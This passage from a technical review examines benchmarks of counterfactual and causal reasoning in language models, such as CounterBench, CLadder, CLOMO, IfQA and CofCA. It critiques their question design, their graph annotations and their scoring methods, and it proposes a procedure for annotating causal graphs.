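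The chance that at least one event has an unlisted cause grows with the length of the chain. Suppose that each event after the first has an independent 10% chance of such a cause. In the five-event chain, Wusk fails to occur only if all four unlisted causes are absent, which has a probability of 0.9⁴, or 66%, so "no" is still the better answer. With nine events, the probability falls to 0.9⁸, or 43%, and "yes" becomes the better answer. The assumption that there are no unlisted causes therefore matters most for long chains, which are supposed to make the hardest questions.

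The wording alone doesn't require a reader to assume that the stated causes are the only ones, and the sample questions that Chen and colleagues print never say so. The assumption is still reasonable, because people who set puzzles usually mention everything that matters, the invented names don't suggest any other cause, and the only allowed answers are "yes" and "no". But a model that replies "this can't be determined" would get no credit despite making no logical mistake. CLadder avoids this problem by including a clause about unmentioned factors. The word "together" also needs its own clause, such as "Morv occurs exactly when both occur", because two heaters can together warm a room that either could have warmed alone.

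### Scores on CounterBench

Chen and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and earlier. GPT-4o scored 52.8% with plain prompting and 75.8% with CausalCoT. DeepSeek-V3 went from 51.9% to 74.2%, while GPT-3.5 scored about 50% with either prompt. With plain prompting, GPT-4o mini and two other models gave the same answer to every question in four of the five question types, so they scored exactly 50% on those types.

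Chen and colleagues attributed 12% of the errors that models made with CausalCoT to a wrong graph or wrong starting values, 86% to the inference that followed, and 2% to a final answer that contradicted the model's own calculation. They take this as evidence that models struggle to derive the outcome even from a correct graph. That is plausible for models of that period, but a model that drew the right graph and then allowed for unlisted causes would also be counted in the 86%. The error analysis doesn't separate such answers from failed derivations.

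Gemini-1.5-flash scores 89.9% with CoIn, the paper's own method, and 71.0% with CausalCoT. CoIn has the model extract the facts, infer the starting conditions, make the change, trace its effects forward, and then check the chain backwards, returning to an earlier step if something doesn't fit. It works best on basic questions (98.4%) and worst on backdoor questions (74.5%), which involve a shared cause. The low backdoor score is a little surprising. A shared cause is a serious problem when estimating an effect from data, but these questions supply the causal relations, so the model only has to cut the arrow into the event it changes.

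Results from 2026 conflict. Wang and colleagues ran six leading models on CounterBench and reported scores from 76.7% for Qwen3-Max to 85.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 83.6%. Clarke and colleagues asked for a one-word answer and got 51.9% from GPT-5.5 without reasoning and 50.3% with it. Every other GPT model they tried also scored near 50%, while their random forest scored 79.1%.

Neither paper explains the gap of more than 30 points. Wang and colleagues may not have scored the full set, since 85.71% of 1,200 is not a whole number of questions, but that would hardly account for so large a difference. Clarke and colleagues take their result to suggest that skill on CLadder does not carry over to a similar benchmark. But GPT-5.5 can probably follow a chain of seven events, since it gets 94% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals. The low score may instead come from the prompt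 or from the missing clause about unlisted causes. The second explanation would be easy to test by adding the clause to all 1,200 questions and running the same models again.

For now, CounterBench is a poor way to rank strong models. In Wang and colleagues' results, the six models score within nine points of each other, and their order agrees only weakly with a general index of model ability (a rank correlation of 0.37, which is a rough estimate with only six models). In Clarke and colleagues' results, CounterBench doesn't separate GPT models at all.

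### What computed answers are worth

When a question is generated from a known causal model, its answer can be calculated from the stated numbers. Checking the answers with separate code is still useful. Xu and colleagues did this for 8,365 CLadder questions, and their answers differed from CLadder's on 60 of them. A generator also allows controlled comparisons that are rarely possible with collected questions, such as keeping the same graph but changing the names, or keeping the same numbers but changing the query. It can also produce new questions to replace those that models may have seen in training. GPT-5.5 did about as well on Clarke and colleagues' new questions as on the published ones, which is evidence against simple memorisation.

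Generating new questions doesn't help if a model has learned the generator's patterns. Four small models trained on 2,000 published CLadder questions and their answers all scored above 80% on new ones. We can't tell from the scores alone whether they learned shortcuts or the formulas. Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping the generator private, or at least reporting a simple trained classifier's score alongside those of the language models. The generator can also run out of new questions. For one of the ten query types, it could produce only 74 distinct questions.

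The larger limitation is that these worlds are small and tidy. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes CLadder as a closed setting, in which the problem statement contains the causal graph and all the numbers. A model never has to decide which variables matter or notice that a crucial one is missing. Anyone who asks what would have happened to a patient on another drug has to do both before calculating anything. I would therefore read a high score as evidence that a model calculates competently in small systems of yes-or-no events, and as weak evidence about how it handles messier problems.

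### Checking the parts against the whole

With a known causal model, an author can also write several questions whose answers must be consistent with one another. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük et al., 2025) does this with the probability of necessity and sufficiency, the probability that an outcome would occur with the cause and would not occur without it.

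In a chain X → C → Y where no cause ever prevents its effect and the background factors are independent, Y depends on X only when C depends on X and Y depends on C. If these dependencies have probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, Y depends on X with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The same calculation works in larger graphs if every path from X to Y passes through C.

The correct answers here are 0.8 and 0.5 for the two links and their product, 0.40, for the whole. A model that answers 0.6, 0.5 and 0.30 is consistent, but two of its answers are wrong. A model that answers 0.8, 0.5 and 0.60 has both links right but hasn't combined them. Maasch and colleagues sort models into four groups by whether their answers are valid (close to the truth) and whether they are consistent (agree with each other). A model can be valid but inconsistent when the marking allows a margin of error. With a margin of 0.05, link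 answers of 0.75 and 0.48 are acceptable, and so is a direct answer of 0.44 for the whole. But the links multiply to 0.36, which differs from the direct answer by 0.08, more than the margin allows.

Maasch and colleagues tried this on seven models from the Llama, Phi and GPT families, using one mathematical word problem. They calculated probabilities from the models' answers to a series of simpler questions instead of asking for them directly. Errors grew as the causal paths became more complex for every model except o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The evidence is limited to a single word problem and models from 2025 or earlier. Still, the method has an advantage over CLadder and CounterBench because it can reveal a mistake about one part of a problem even when a model guesses the overall answer correctly.

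The author must know the correct rule for combining the parts. In linear models, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. For the alarm clock, they add up to 0.093 while the total is 0.098, because the husband's effect on the ringing changes slightly when his wife has also set the alarm. A benchmark that applied the linear rule here with a tight enough margin would mark a language model as inconsistent even if all its answers were correct.

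## Extracting causal variables and reference graphs from existing datasets

An author can also add causal structure to existing questions. These questions tend to read more naturally than generated ones, and they can involve pictures or programs as well as text. However, their reference answers don't depend on the added graph, so an annotator's mistake in the graph can easily go unnoticed. In CLadder, by contrast, a wrong arrow can produce a wrong answer, which someone can catch by recomputing the answers.

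Yang and colleagues labeled each item in their eleven datasets with the exposure, covariates, mediator and outcome, a graph of the factual case, the changed value of the exposure, and a graph of the counterfactual case. They can then test a language model on each step separately, for example by giving it the correct variables and asking only for the arrows between them.

| Dataset | Data | What the question changes | Roles only partly present in the source | Items |
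|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRASS | Text | An everyday event | Z, M | 274 |
| CLOMO | Text | The premise that an argument needs | None | 1,100 |
| RNN-Typology | Text | The word order of a sentence | None | 584 |
| CVQA-Bool | Text, images | What is in a scene | Z, M | 1,130 |
| CVQA-Count | Text, images | The number of objects in a scene | Z, M | 2,011 |
| COCO | Text, images | One noun in a caption, with a matching image | M | 17,410 |
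| Arithmetic | Symbols | The number base | None | 6,000 |
| MalAlgoQA | Text, symbols | The reasoning that leads to an answer | Z, M | 807 |
| HumanEval-Exe | Text, code | A coding convention | Z | 981 |
| Open-Critic | Text, code | The description of a program | Z | 8,910 |
| Code-Preference | Text, code | The program itself | Z, M | 9,389 |

The datasets total 48,596 items, nearly three quarters of them from COCO, Code-Preference and Open-Critic. The fourth column gives Yang and colleagues' own assessment. In eight of the eleven datasets, at least one role is only partly present in the source, so the annotator has to supply the rest.

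### A treasure chest with nine arrows

One CRASS item concerns a woman who opens a treasure chest. The question is what would have happened if she had not, and the correct option is that the chest would have remained closed. Yang and colleagues give it these roles:

| Role | Factual case | Counterfactual case |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (X) | Act of opening treasure chest | Omission of opening action |
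| Covariates (Z) | Key possession, physical capability | The same |
| Mediator (M) | Lock mechanism release | Lock state preservation |
| Outcome (Y) | Chest opened | Chest remains closed |

The factual graph has nine arrows. Six come from the two covariates, each of which has an arrow to the act of opening, to the lock and to the chest. The other three run from the act to the lock, from the lock to the chest, and from the act directly to the chest. The counterfactual graph has seven arrows because it correctly represents the intervention by deleting the two from the covariates to the act.

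The variables are more doubtful. The item mentions neither a key nor a lock, and a reader doesn't need either to see that a chest nobody opens stays closed. Someone else might reasonably list the woman's curiosity or whether the chest was locked as a covariate. A model that gave those answers would lose marks for failing to guess what the annotator had imagined. The exposure and the outcome are also nearly the same event. If "opens" means she succeeds, the chest is open by definition, and the arrow between exposure and outcome doesn't represent a cause.

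An arrow from A to B is justified if changing A would change B while the other direct causes of B stay the same. The printed graph is most plausible if the "act" is an attempt to open the chest. Having the key then affects whether the lock releases, but once the lock has released and the woman is pulling at the lid, the key makes no further difference. The direct arrow from the key to the open chest therefore fails the test. The arrow from physical capability to the lock also fails, since turning a key takes hardly any strength. The other seven arrows are defensible. For example, she might not try without a key, and a weak person might be unable to lift a heavy lid even after the lock releases.

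A model that drew only those seven arrows would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 7/9 against the printed graph, giving an F1 of 0.875. Its score would be below 1 only because it left out two arrows that probably shouldn't be in the graph.

Yang and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a person running a marathon collapses. Their reference mediator is dehydration. One prompting method led models to answer "lack of training" or "overexertion" instead, which Yang and colleagues consider overanalysis because the text does not directly support those answers. But the text doesn't mention dehydration either. All three are plausible guesses, and nothing in the item lets a reader choose between them.

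### Numbers that cause the number base

Yang and colleagues print one annotated example from each dataset, plus a second for arithmetic. Several contain arrows that are plainly wrong.

The first arithmetic example adds 14 and 57. In base 10 the sum is 71. In base 8 the same digits mean twelve and forty-seven, and their sum, fifty-nine, is written 73. The number base is the exposure and the two numbers are covariates, which is sensible. But the factual graph has arrows from 14 and 57 to "10-based system". Changing either number would not change the base, so neither arrow can be right. They come from the general graph, which has an arrow from covariate to exposure. That arrow makes sense in the tutoring example, because parental income does influence who gets a tutor.

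The second arithmetic example adds EC and DD in base 16, which gives 1C9. Neither EC nor DD is a number in base 10, so there is no factual sum, and the annotation gives "N.A." for both the mediator and the outcome. The factual graph has only two arrows left, from EC and DD to the base-10 system. The item is therefore an ordinary calculation in base 16, with no factual case for a counterfactual to change.

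One image item asks whether there is a red sandal in a photograph, and then whether there would be one if somebody removed all the shoes. The covariates listed for this item include "visual recognition capability", with an arrow to "presence of red sandal". A viewer with poor eyesight might miss the sandal, but it would still be there. The annotation mixes up two systems, the scene in the photograph and a person looking at it. The listed mediator, the fact that a sandal is a kind of shoe, is part of neither system. Answering the question requires that fact, but removing the shoes doesn't change it, so it can't mediate the effect of removing them.

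Another problem with the sandal item is that its exposure is the presence of the red sandal in the factual case but the removal of all shoes in the counterfactual case. These are not two values of one variable. The plate-counting item has a different problem, because the fact that the picture contains one plate appears as the exposure ("current plate presence"), a covariate ("original plate count") and the outcome ("1"). An intervention that adds two plates is supposed to leave covariates unchanged, but here it is hard to separate the covariate from what the intervention changes.

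In the word-order example, the mediator labels seem to be swapped. The factual sentence, "tim saw lucas", is in the usual English subject-verb-object (SVO) order, but its mediator is "SOV reordering operation", which would move the verb to the end. The counterfactual sentence, "tim lucas saw", has its verb at the end, but its mediator is "SVO restoration operation". If the scoring follows these labels, a model that correctly matches each operation to the resulting sentence will be marked wrong both times.

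Open-Critic and Code-Preference show where many of these problems come from. Their printed examples use the same program, a nested loop that prints combinations of digits. Open-Critic treats an explanation of the code as the exposure and the code as the outcome, and Code-Preference reverses them because its task is to describe the code rather than write it. So the exposure is roughly what the model receives, and the outcome is what it has to produce. The graph then describes how somebody gets from a question to an answer, which is a legitimate thing to model, but it isn't a graph of the situation in the question. This also explains why the mediator of the base-8 sum consists of converting the numbers to base 10 and converting the total back. A person who adds directly in base 8, carrying at eight instead of ten, gets 73 without either conversion.

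### What a fixed set of arrows would score

Most of the printed graphs contain the same six kinds of arrow: Z→X, Z→M, Z→Y, X→M, M→Y and X→Y. A short program could therefore draw all six every time from the list of roles, without reading the question. The scores below are this report's own calculation, based on counting arrows in the printed factual graphs, and are not results from the paper.

| Printed factual graph | Arrows in the reference | Arrows the rule draws | Correct | F1 |
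|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRASS, CLOMO, RNN-Typology, CVQA-Bool, CVQA-Count, COCO, Arithmetic in base 8 (each) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1.00 |
| MalAlgoQA | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Code-Preference | 11 | 12 | 11 | 0.96 |
| Open-Critic | 11 | 12 | 11 | 0.96 |
| HumanEval-Exe | 7 | 12 | 7 | 0.74 |

HumanEval-Exe has the lowest score because its reference graph omits arrows. The item is about what a program would return if list positions were numbered from 1 instead of 0. It has three covariates (the list, a threshold and the comparison algorithm), so the rule produces three arrows each for Z→X, Z→M and Z→Y, and one each for the other three kinds. The reference contains only seven of these twelve arrows, so precision is 7/12, recall is 1, and F1 is 14/19, or about 0.74. One missing arrow runs from the comparison algorithm to the program's output, although a different algorithm could change the output. The Open-Critic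 and Code-Preference graphs each lack one arrow, from the loop structure to the outcome. The Open-Critic graph also lists one arrow twice, but the table counts it once. The base-16 sum is not in the table because it has no factual mediator or outcome.

The average over the eleven datasets is 0.97. Yang and colleagues report that language models mostly scored above 0.9 on this task, and they attribute the high scores to its "rule-based nature". That explanation seems correct, and it limits what we can conclude from the scores. The prompt gives the model the correct variables already sorted into exposure, covariates, mediator and outcome, so a model that knows the standard diagram has almost nothing left to work out. It could draw the arrows from 14 and 57 to the number base for the same reason the annotator did, and get a perfect score. Eleven examples are a small sample of 48,596 items, though,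 and the unprinted graphs may vary more.

It is also unclear which graph the models had to draw. The task description refers to the relationships among the factual variables, while the description of the results refers to the counterfactual graph. The difference matters because two of the printed counterfactual graphs, for HumanEval-Exe and MalAlgoQA, keep the arrows from the covariates to the exposure, which the intervention should delete. Against these graphs, a rule that ignores the intervention scores higher than one that applies it correctly, although a test of interventions is supposed to detect that mistake. On HumanEval-Exe, the correct rule draws nine arrows, gets four right and scores 0.50, while the rule that ignores the intervention draws all twelve, gets seven right and scores 0.74. On MalAlgoQA, the correct rule scores 0.91 and the other scores 1.00.

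The same arrow remains in the paper's opening illustration, about an online shop that recommends products. There, the customer's browsing history influences whether a recommendation appears, even after someone has switched the recommendation off by hand. The graph also has only four arrows, with none from browsing history to time on the page and none directly from the recommendation to the purchase. Adding that direct arrow would mean claiming that the recommendation can affect the purchase without changing how long the customer stays, and an annotator should have to decide whether to make that claim for each item.

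### Who drew the graphs

In the first version of their paper, from May 2025, Yang and colleagues say they carried out "a careful manual curation process". The version published at ICLR in 2026 drops this phrase and describes the work as preprocessing. Neither version states who the annotators were, how many there were, what instructions they followed, or whether a language model drafted any of the annotations. Neither reports that two people annotated the same item, so there is no measure of agreement between annotators.

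The size of the collection makes these omissions more serious. At two minutes an item, annotating 48,596 items would take one person about 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks. Two minutes is not long for choosing the variables and drawing two graphs. Some datasets are regular enough that a script could do much of the annotation. In Arithmetic, for instance, only the numbers and the base vary. Using a script would be a good method, but readers need to know about it because one mistake in the script can affect thousands of items.

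Neither version describes how the scoring matched variable names. The models answer in free text, so a model might write "the lock opens" where the reference has "lock mechanism release". Exact matching would reject this answer, and would probably have produced much lower scores than those in the paper. Even the reference annotations are sometimes inconsistent. In CLOMO, the list of roles has "Causal attribution mechanism (direct vs indirect)", while the arrows have only "Causal attribution mechanism". The scoring must therefore have allowed some variation in wording, or a person or another model must have judged the matches. Either method would introduce errors, and these would affect mediators most, because mediators are often absent from the text and can be described in many ways.

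Yang and colleagues' conference slides list a total of about 48,000 items but don't link to the data or code. No public reviews or data release that would supply the missing details are easy to find. Until the annotations are public, outsiders can check only the printed examples.

### Graphs extracted from news

Inventing details, such as a key for a treasure chest, is partly a result of using very short texts. News articles contain more detail, and journalists often state causes outright. *Causal Cartographer* (Gendron, Rožanec and colleagues, 2025) used o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to turn news about oil prices into one large network. The model processed reports of 500 events from 2020 one after another. For each report, it listed the variables, added unmentioned ones that might directly affect them, looked for matches among the variables already in the network, and recorded the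 causal relations. The resulting network has 975 variables and 1,337 relations.

Their format avoids some of the problems in the printed annotations of Yang and colleagues. It gives each variable a name, a description and a set of possible values, and stores the variable's value in each article separately. For example, "India Oil Diversification Strategy" is either true or false and appears in three articles. An annotator filling in this form for the sandal item would notice that "presence of red sandal" and "removal of all shoes" can't be values of the same variable. The form also has an optional field for the passage that supports the variable. Requiring this field would be useful because it would separate what an article reports from what the model has added.

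Matching variables across articles is harder. Before the model adds a variable, software finds the three existing ones closest in meaning, and their neighbours up to two steps away, so that the model can reuse one of them. This doesn't always seem to work. The variables that connect large parts of the network include both "US-Iran Flare-up" and "US-Iran Tensions Easing", which are arguably two values of a single variable. Gendron and colleagues also acknowledge that the order in which the model reads the articles affects the final network, although that order has no bearing on what caused what.

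The network contains 149 cycles, the longest with 14 variables. Some of these may represent real feedback, since a high oil price encourages production, which lowers the price. But the three-step procedure for counterfactuals assumes a graph without cycles. (Yang and colleagues, in the first version of their paper, list feedback loops among the things their four roles may not capture.) One solution is to give each variable a date, so that the price in March affects production in April, which affects the price in May.

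Gendron and colleagues also have a way to get reference answers for counterfactual questions about real events, where nobody can observe what would have happened. They look for two articles that report on the same outcome variable and whose causes differ in only one respect. Suppose that whether the oil price falls depends only on how severe a pandemic is and whether producers cut their output. One article reports a severe pandemic, no cut and a falling price. Another reports an equally severe pandemic, a cut and a stable price. The researchers can then ask what the price in the first article would have done if producers had cut output, and take "stable" from the second article as the reference answer. They combined questions made this way with simpler ones that each draw on a single article to make a balanced set of 400.

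The method works only if the listed causes fully determine the outcome. If the storage tanks were also full at the time of the first article and half empty at the time of the second, the price might have fallen even with the cut. Gendron and colleagues prove that matching gives the correct counterfactual when the list of causes is complete, but say that nobody can guarantee this in the real world. A complete list seems very unlikely for oil prices. An arrow in the network means only that an article asserted a causal relation, or that o3-mini read it that way. The experiments test answers to the 400 questions and don't check whether the arrows are right.

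An earlier paper, *Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models* (Gendron, Rožanec and colleagues, 2024), does test whether extracted arrows are correct. It had several models extract graphs from CLadder questions, where the correct graph is known, and counted the changes to variables and arrows needed to turn each extracted graph into the correct one. The average was 0.6 for GPT-3.5, 0.9 for GPT-4o, 2.4 for LLaMA-3.1 and 2.7 for GPT-4o-mini. These models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. But the graphs have only three or four variables, and CLadder states the relations in plain words such as "has a direct effect on", so an average of even one correction per graph gives little reassurance about graphs extracted from news articles.

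The news data had no correct graphs to compare with. The researchers had collected 5,486 events but concentrated on a handful of documents that they could check by hand. They also had the models rate the plausibility of their own graphs from 0 to 1, but the CLadder results show that these ratings can't replace checking. LLaMA-3.1 rated its graphs 0.77 on average and GPT-4o rated its own 0.51, although LLaMA-3.1's graphs needed almost three times as many corrections. Plausibility is also a poor measure of faithfulness, because a faithful graph of a story in which ear shape affects tar in the lungs should look implausible.

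### A procedure for annotating graphs

Anyone adding graphs to existing questions can avoid most of these errors by writing down a rule for each role. Each rule below would have prevented at least one error in the printed annotations.

| Role | Rule | What it would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Name one variable and write down both of its values | The sandal that becomes "removal of all shoes" |
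| Covariate | List facts about the case, not about the person answering, and label any that the text does not mention as inferred | "Visual recognition capability", "key possession" |
| Mediator | Choose something that changes with the exposure and changes the outcome in turn, or write "none" | The fact that a sandal is a shoe |
| Outcome | Name what the question asks for and write down its value in both cases | The "N.A." in the base-16 sum |

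Allowing "none" is important because annotators will invent a mediator if the form requires one for every item. The sandal item, for example, needs only an exposure (whether the shoes are there), an outcome (whether there is a red sandal) and one arrow between them.

Two people should then annotate each item independently. The author should measure their agreement separately for each role, because high agreement on easy roles can mask low agreement on hard ones. Two annotators will nearly always agree on the exposure, which usually appears in the question. If one lists the key and the woman's strength as covariates, and the other lists the key and whether the chest was locked, they share one entry out of two, and the F1 between them is 0.5. Low agreement on covariates or mediators means that the rule is unclear or that the text doesn't contain enough information to decide. In the second case,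 it would be better to drop that role from the scoring than to have a third person choose between the annotations.

For arrows, the simplest measure is the share of possible arrows on which the annotators agree, but it can mislead. The treasure chest has five variables and therefore 20 possible arrows, counting both directions. If one annotator draws the nine printed arrows and the other draws the seven that passed the test, they agree on 18 of the 20, or 90%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with what two people would reach if they drew the same numbers of arrows at random:

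κ = (0.90 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) ≈ 0.79

The correction matters more in larger graphs, where most pairs of variables have no arrow. A graph with 12 variables has 132 possible arrows. Two annotators who each draw 12 arrows and have none in common still agree on 108 of the 132, or 82%, but their kappa is slightly below zero.

The F1 between the two treasure-chest annotators is 0.875, so a model that scores 0.88 against one annotator's graph has done as well as the other annotator. A score of 0.95 may mean that a model understands the item better, or only that it makes the same habitual choices as the annotator whose graph is used for scoring.

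High agreement doesn't show that a graph is correct. Two people who both draw the standard six kinds of arrow will agree perfectly that 14 causes the number base. This is why annotators also need to test each arrow, by asking whether changing the cause would change the effect while the effect's other direct causes stay the same. In the base-8 sum, a suitable mediator is the pair of quantities that the numerals stand for, which are 14 and 57 in base 10 but twelve and forty-seven in base 8. Five arrows pass the test:

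- Each of the two numerals affects the quantities.
- The base affects the quantities.
- The quantities affect the written sum.
- The base also affects the written sum directly, because fifty-nine is written 59 in base 10 and 73 in base 8.

The arrows from the numerals to the base fail the test, and so do the direct arrows from the numerals to the written sum, since the numerals affect the sum only through the quantities. The rule that always draws six kinds of arrow gets five out of nine arrows right against this graph and scores 0.71 instead of 1.00. Testing the arrows also makes the drawing task harder to pass by always drawing the same kinds of arrow, because different items then have graphs of different shapes.

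Some arrows will remain open to dispute because readers can disagree about, for example, whether the woman would have tried to open the chest without a key. Benchmark designers can store more than one acceptable graph, compare the model's answer with each, and keep the best score. Alternatively, annotators can label disputed arrows as optional, and the scoring can ignore them whether or not the model draws them. With the two doubtful arrows labelled optional, both treasure-chest graphs would score 1.00. Scoring also needs to allow for different variable names. Designers can list accepted synonyms or, when the task is only to draw arrows, number the variables so that the model doesn't have to repeat their names.

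A program should produce the counterfactual graph by deleting every arrow into the exposure, which would have prevented the errors in HumanEval-Exe and MalAlgoQA. It can also find cycles, duplicate arrows, missing values, and arrows whose labels don't appear in the list of roles.

Having two people annotate all 48,596 items would be expensive, but an author can estimate the error rate from a sample. If 10% of the graphs in a large dataset contain a wrong arrow, a random sample of 200 will usually give an estimate between about 6% and 14%. Sampling 200 items from each of the eleven datasets gives 2,200 items. At five minutes an item, two people could each annotate all of them in under five weeks.

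## Text questions and the influence of prior knowledge

To answer a question about everyday events, a language model can use both the text of the question and what it learned in training. A benchmark made of such questions can therefore overstate or understate the model's ability to reason counterfactually. If the text and the prior knowledge lead to the same answer, the model can be right without using the counterfactual premise. If they conflict, a model that can reason from the premise may still give the answer that is true in the actual world.

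### Answers that common sense supplies

The treasure-chest question from CRASS, whose causal annotation looked doubtful, is an example of the first problem. Yang and colleagues print it with four options: the chest would have remained closed, it would have been open, that is not possible, and "I don't know". Ruling out the last two as filler raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%. The woman did open the chest, so choosing the option that reverses what happened gives the correct answer. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can interpret "not" and has learned that chests don't open by themselves.

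An author could block this shortcut by also asking about outcomes that the premise does not affect. If the woman's brother was setting the table in the next room, the table would have been set whether or not she opened the chest. A model that always reverses the outcome would wrongly answer that the table would not have been set.

The reordered sentences involve habits of grammar rather than facts. In *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen (2019) rearranged sentences from an English corpus into all six orders of subject, verb and object to find out which orders recurrent networks, an older type of language model, learn most easily. Networks trained on the usual English order correctly identified whether a missing verb's subject was singular or plural 95.4% of the time, compared with 90.6% when the verb came last.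 Each network was tested on the same order it was trained on, so no order was counterfactual for it. Yang and colleagues later turned the data into a counterfactual test by pairing sentences such as "tim saw lucas" and "tim lucas saw" and treating the second as what English would look like with a different rule.

A model that turns the first sentence into the second has shown that it can move a verb to the end, but not that it can understand the new language. Asking who saw whom in "tim lucas saw" would test that. Tim saw Lucas if the subject comes first, and Lucas saw Tim if the object does, so a model has to apply the stated rule to get both versions right. The data also have a linguistic weakness. *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages* (2021) points out that the order of subject, verb and object usually goes together with other word-order patterns.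 Japanese, for instance, puts the verb last and also puts its equivalents of "in" and "from" after the noun. Moving only the main parts of an English sentence produces an unusual mixture, which may give the original English order an unfair advantage.

### Editing an argument

Huang, Hong and colleagues (2023) built *CLOMO* from multiple-choice questions about short arguments. In each question, the correct option has a particular logical relation to the argument, such as being an assumption the argument needs. Annotators picked a wrong option and edited the argument until that option had the relation instead. The model has to make a similar edit rather than just choose an option. Of the 1,000 items the paper describes, 38.5% concern necessary assumptions, 36.2% premises that weaken the argument, 18.7% premises that strengthen it, and 6.6% sufficient assumptions.

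In one item, a consumer advocate argues that the government is responsible for the higher cost of gasoline because its policies increased demand, which raised the price. Premise 1 is "The government can bear responsibility for that which it indirectly causes." The argument needs this premise because the government affected the price only indirectly. Premise 2 is "Consumer demand for gasoline cannot increase without causing gasoline prices to increase." The model must edit the argument so that it needs Premise 2 and no longer needs Premise 1.

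The reference edit says that the government "partly leads to" the higher cost and that the price has risen "undoubtedly". The new argument no longer mentions responsibility, so it doesn't need Premise 1. But the edit only partly succeeds, because the argument doesn't need Premise 2 either. An argument fails if a necessary assumption is false, but the advocate can accept that demand sometimes rises without affecting prices, as long as it did affect them this time. A successful edit would make the conclusion general, such as "whatever increases demand for gasoline also increases its price."

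Because many edits can be correct, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge them. Call the original argument A, the edited one A′, and the premises P1 and P2. Let c be 1 if GPT-4 finds that the relation holds and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

s = c(P1, A) × c(P2, A′) − c(P2, A) × c(P2, A′)

which is the same as

s = c(P2, A′) × [c(P1, A) − c(P2, A)]

The part in brackets depends only on the original argument, so the edit affects the score only through c(P2, A′). Under the instructions, the edited argument must no longer need Premise 1, but the formula doesn't measure this. A model could even replace the argument with a new one built around Premise 2 and score 1. A perfect edit can also score 0, which happens if GPT-4 misjudges one of the two original pairs.

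This may partly explain why two human experts averaged only 0.58. GPT-4 scored 0.475 and GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 0.68. LLaMA 2 with 13 billion parameters went from 0.045 to 0.58 after training on 600 items, matching the experts. It probably learned the kind of edit that scores well. A smaller LLaMA model trained without "weaken" items scored 0.22 on them, compared with 0.61 for one trained on all four relations, so what these models learned did not transfer well. On a sample of 50 edits, the automatic score agreed only moderately with human judgements (a kappa of 0.44, compared with 0.68 between the human judges).

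### Changing one real fact

In a question with a false presupposition, the model has to override one fact and keep using the others. *IfQA* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 3,800 such questions, which 188 paid crowdworkers wrote from Wikipedia passages. In one, the model must name the mountain that would be the highest in the world if Mount Everest dropped by 300 metres. Everest would then be 8,848 − 300 = 8,548 metres high. K2 is 8,611 metres, so the answer is K2.

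A model can also answer this question correctly by naming the second-highest mountain, without subtracting anything. Asking again with a drop of 200 metres would reveal this, because Everest would still be the highest, at 8,648 metres. A model has to answer both versions correctly to show that it compared the heights.

Many IfQA questions require even less once the model has the passage. Yu and colleagues found passages by searching for words such as "because" and "originally". Passages with "originally" often state what would have happened otherwise. In one passage, the Tokyo Olympics were originally to begin on 24 July 2020, but the pandemic delayed them. The question is when they would have begun without the pandemic, so the model only has to pick the earlier date. In 75.1% of the questions, the answer is a phrase from the passage.

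The conditional sentences can also confuse the people who write and mark them. One question concerns a video game that came out in North America in 1999 and in Europe in 2001. It supposes that the North American release happened at the same time as the European one, and asks for the year of the European release. Read literally, the premise moves the North American date to 2001 and leaves the European date unchanged, so the answer is 2001. Yu and colleagues count 1999 as correct and present 2001 as an example of poor counterfactual reasoning. The question's writer probably meant to move the European date, but a model that followed the wording would be marked wrong.

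The early results mostly reflect how well models could find facts. GPT-3, reasoning step by step from memory, matched the reference answer exactly on 27.4% of the test questions. With passages from a search engine, it reached 46.1%. But even when the search had found the relevant passage, a smaller system trained on IfQA answered only 225 of 540 questions correctly.

### Replacing the facts altogether

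Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CofCA*, tried to stop models from answering from stored knowledge. They had a language model replace the names, dates and other details in 300 Wikipedia passages, then translated the result into Chinese and back to change the wording. Radio City, India's first private FM station, became Permission, "Africa's second public FM radio station", with a launch date of 4 August 2002. Each passage has three questions, which take two, three and four steps to answer. A model that gives the correct launch date must have taken it from the passage, since the station doesn't exist. The questions test reading under invented facts rather than reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, because they contain no "if" and describe no intervention.

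GPT-4's answers exactly matched the reference on 69.9% of questions from HotpotQA, an existing two-step dataset based on real Wikipedia articles, but on only 53.1% of the two-step CofCA questions. Exact matching is strict and rejects "4 August 2002" if the reference is "2002", but a more lenient marking method raised both scores by about five points and left the gap at 17 points.

Wu, Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to memory, which helps with real articles and not with invented ones. The two sets of questions also differ in other ways, however, because people wrote one and a language model wrote the other. A second experiment started from the same kind of passages and tested each stage of the rewriting:

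| Model | Original HotpotQA | Details replaced | Details replaced and text paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.4% | 65.6% | 63.5% |
| o1-preview | 78.4% | 71.6% | 68.2% |

GPT-4 now loses about 8 points instead of 17. The last 2 points come from paraphrasing, after the real names and dates have been removed, so losing access to memorised answers can't easily explain them. The rewritten text may be harder to follow. Replacing details one at a time can also break the connections between them. The real Radio City started in Bengaluru in 2001 and reached Mumbai in 2004. In the rewritten passage, the station is called Permission and was launched in 2002, but it was also "first launched" in one city in 2008 and launched in another in 2006. A program that shifted every date by the same number of years would have kept the story consistent.

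### Edits that follow the causes

A model can also fail by changing too much. When asked to rewrite a story with one event different, it may write something that sounds natural but changes things the event could not have affected. In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues built a benchmark to distinguish such rewrites from edits that follow the causal structure. In one story, a professor has noticed that the night sky stays clear whenever he plays classical music on the way to the observatory. One night he drives in silence, clouds roll in, and he misses a comet. When asked what would have happened if he had played classical music, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that the sky would have been clear. In fact he would still have missed the comet, because music doesn't affect the weather.

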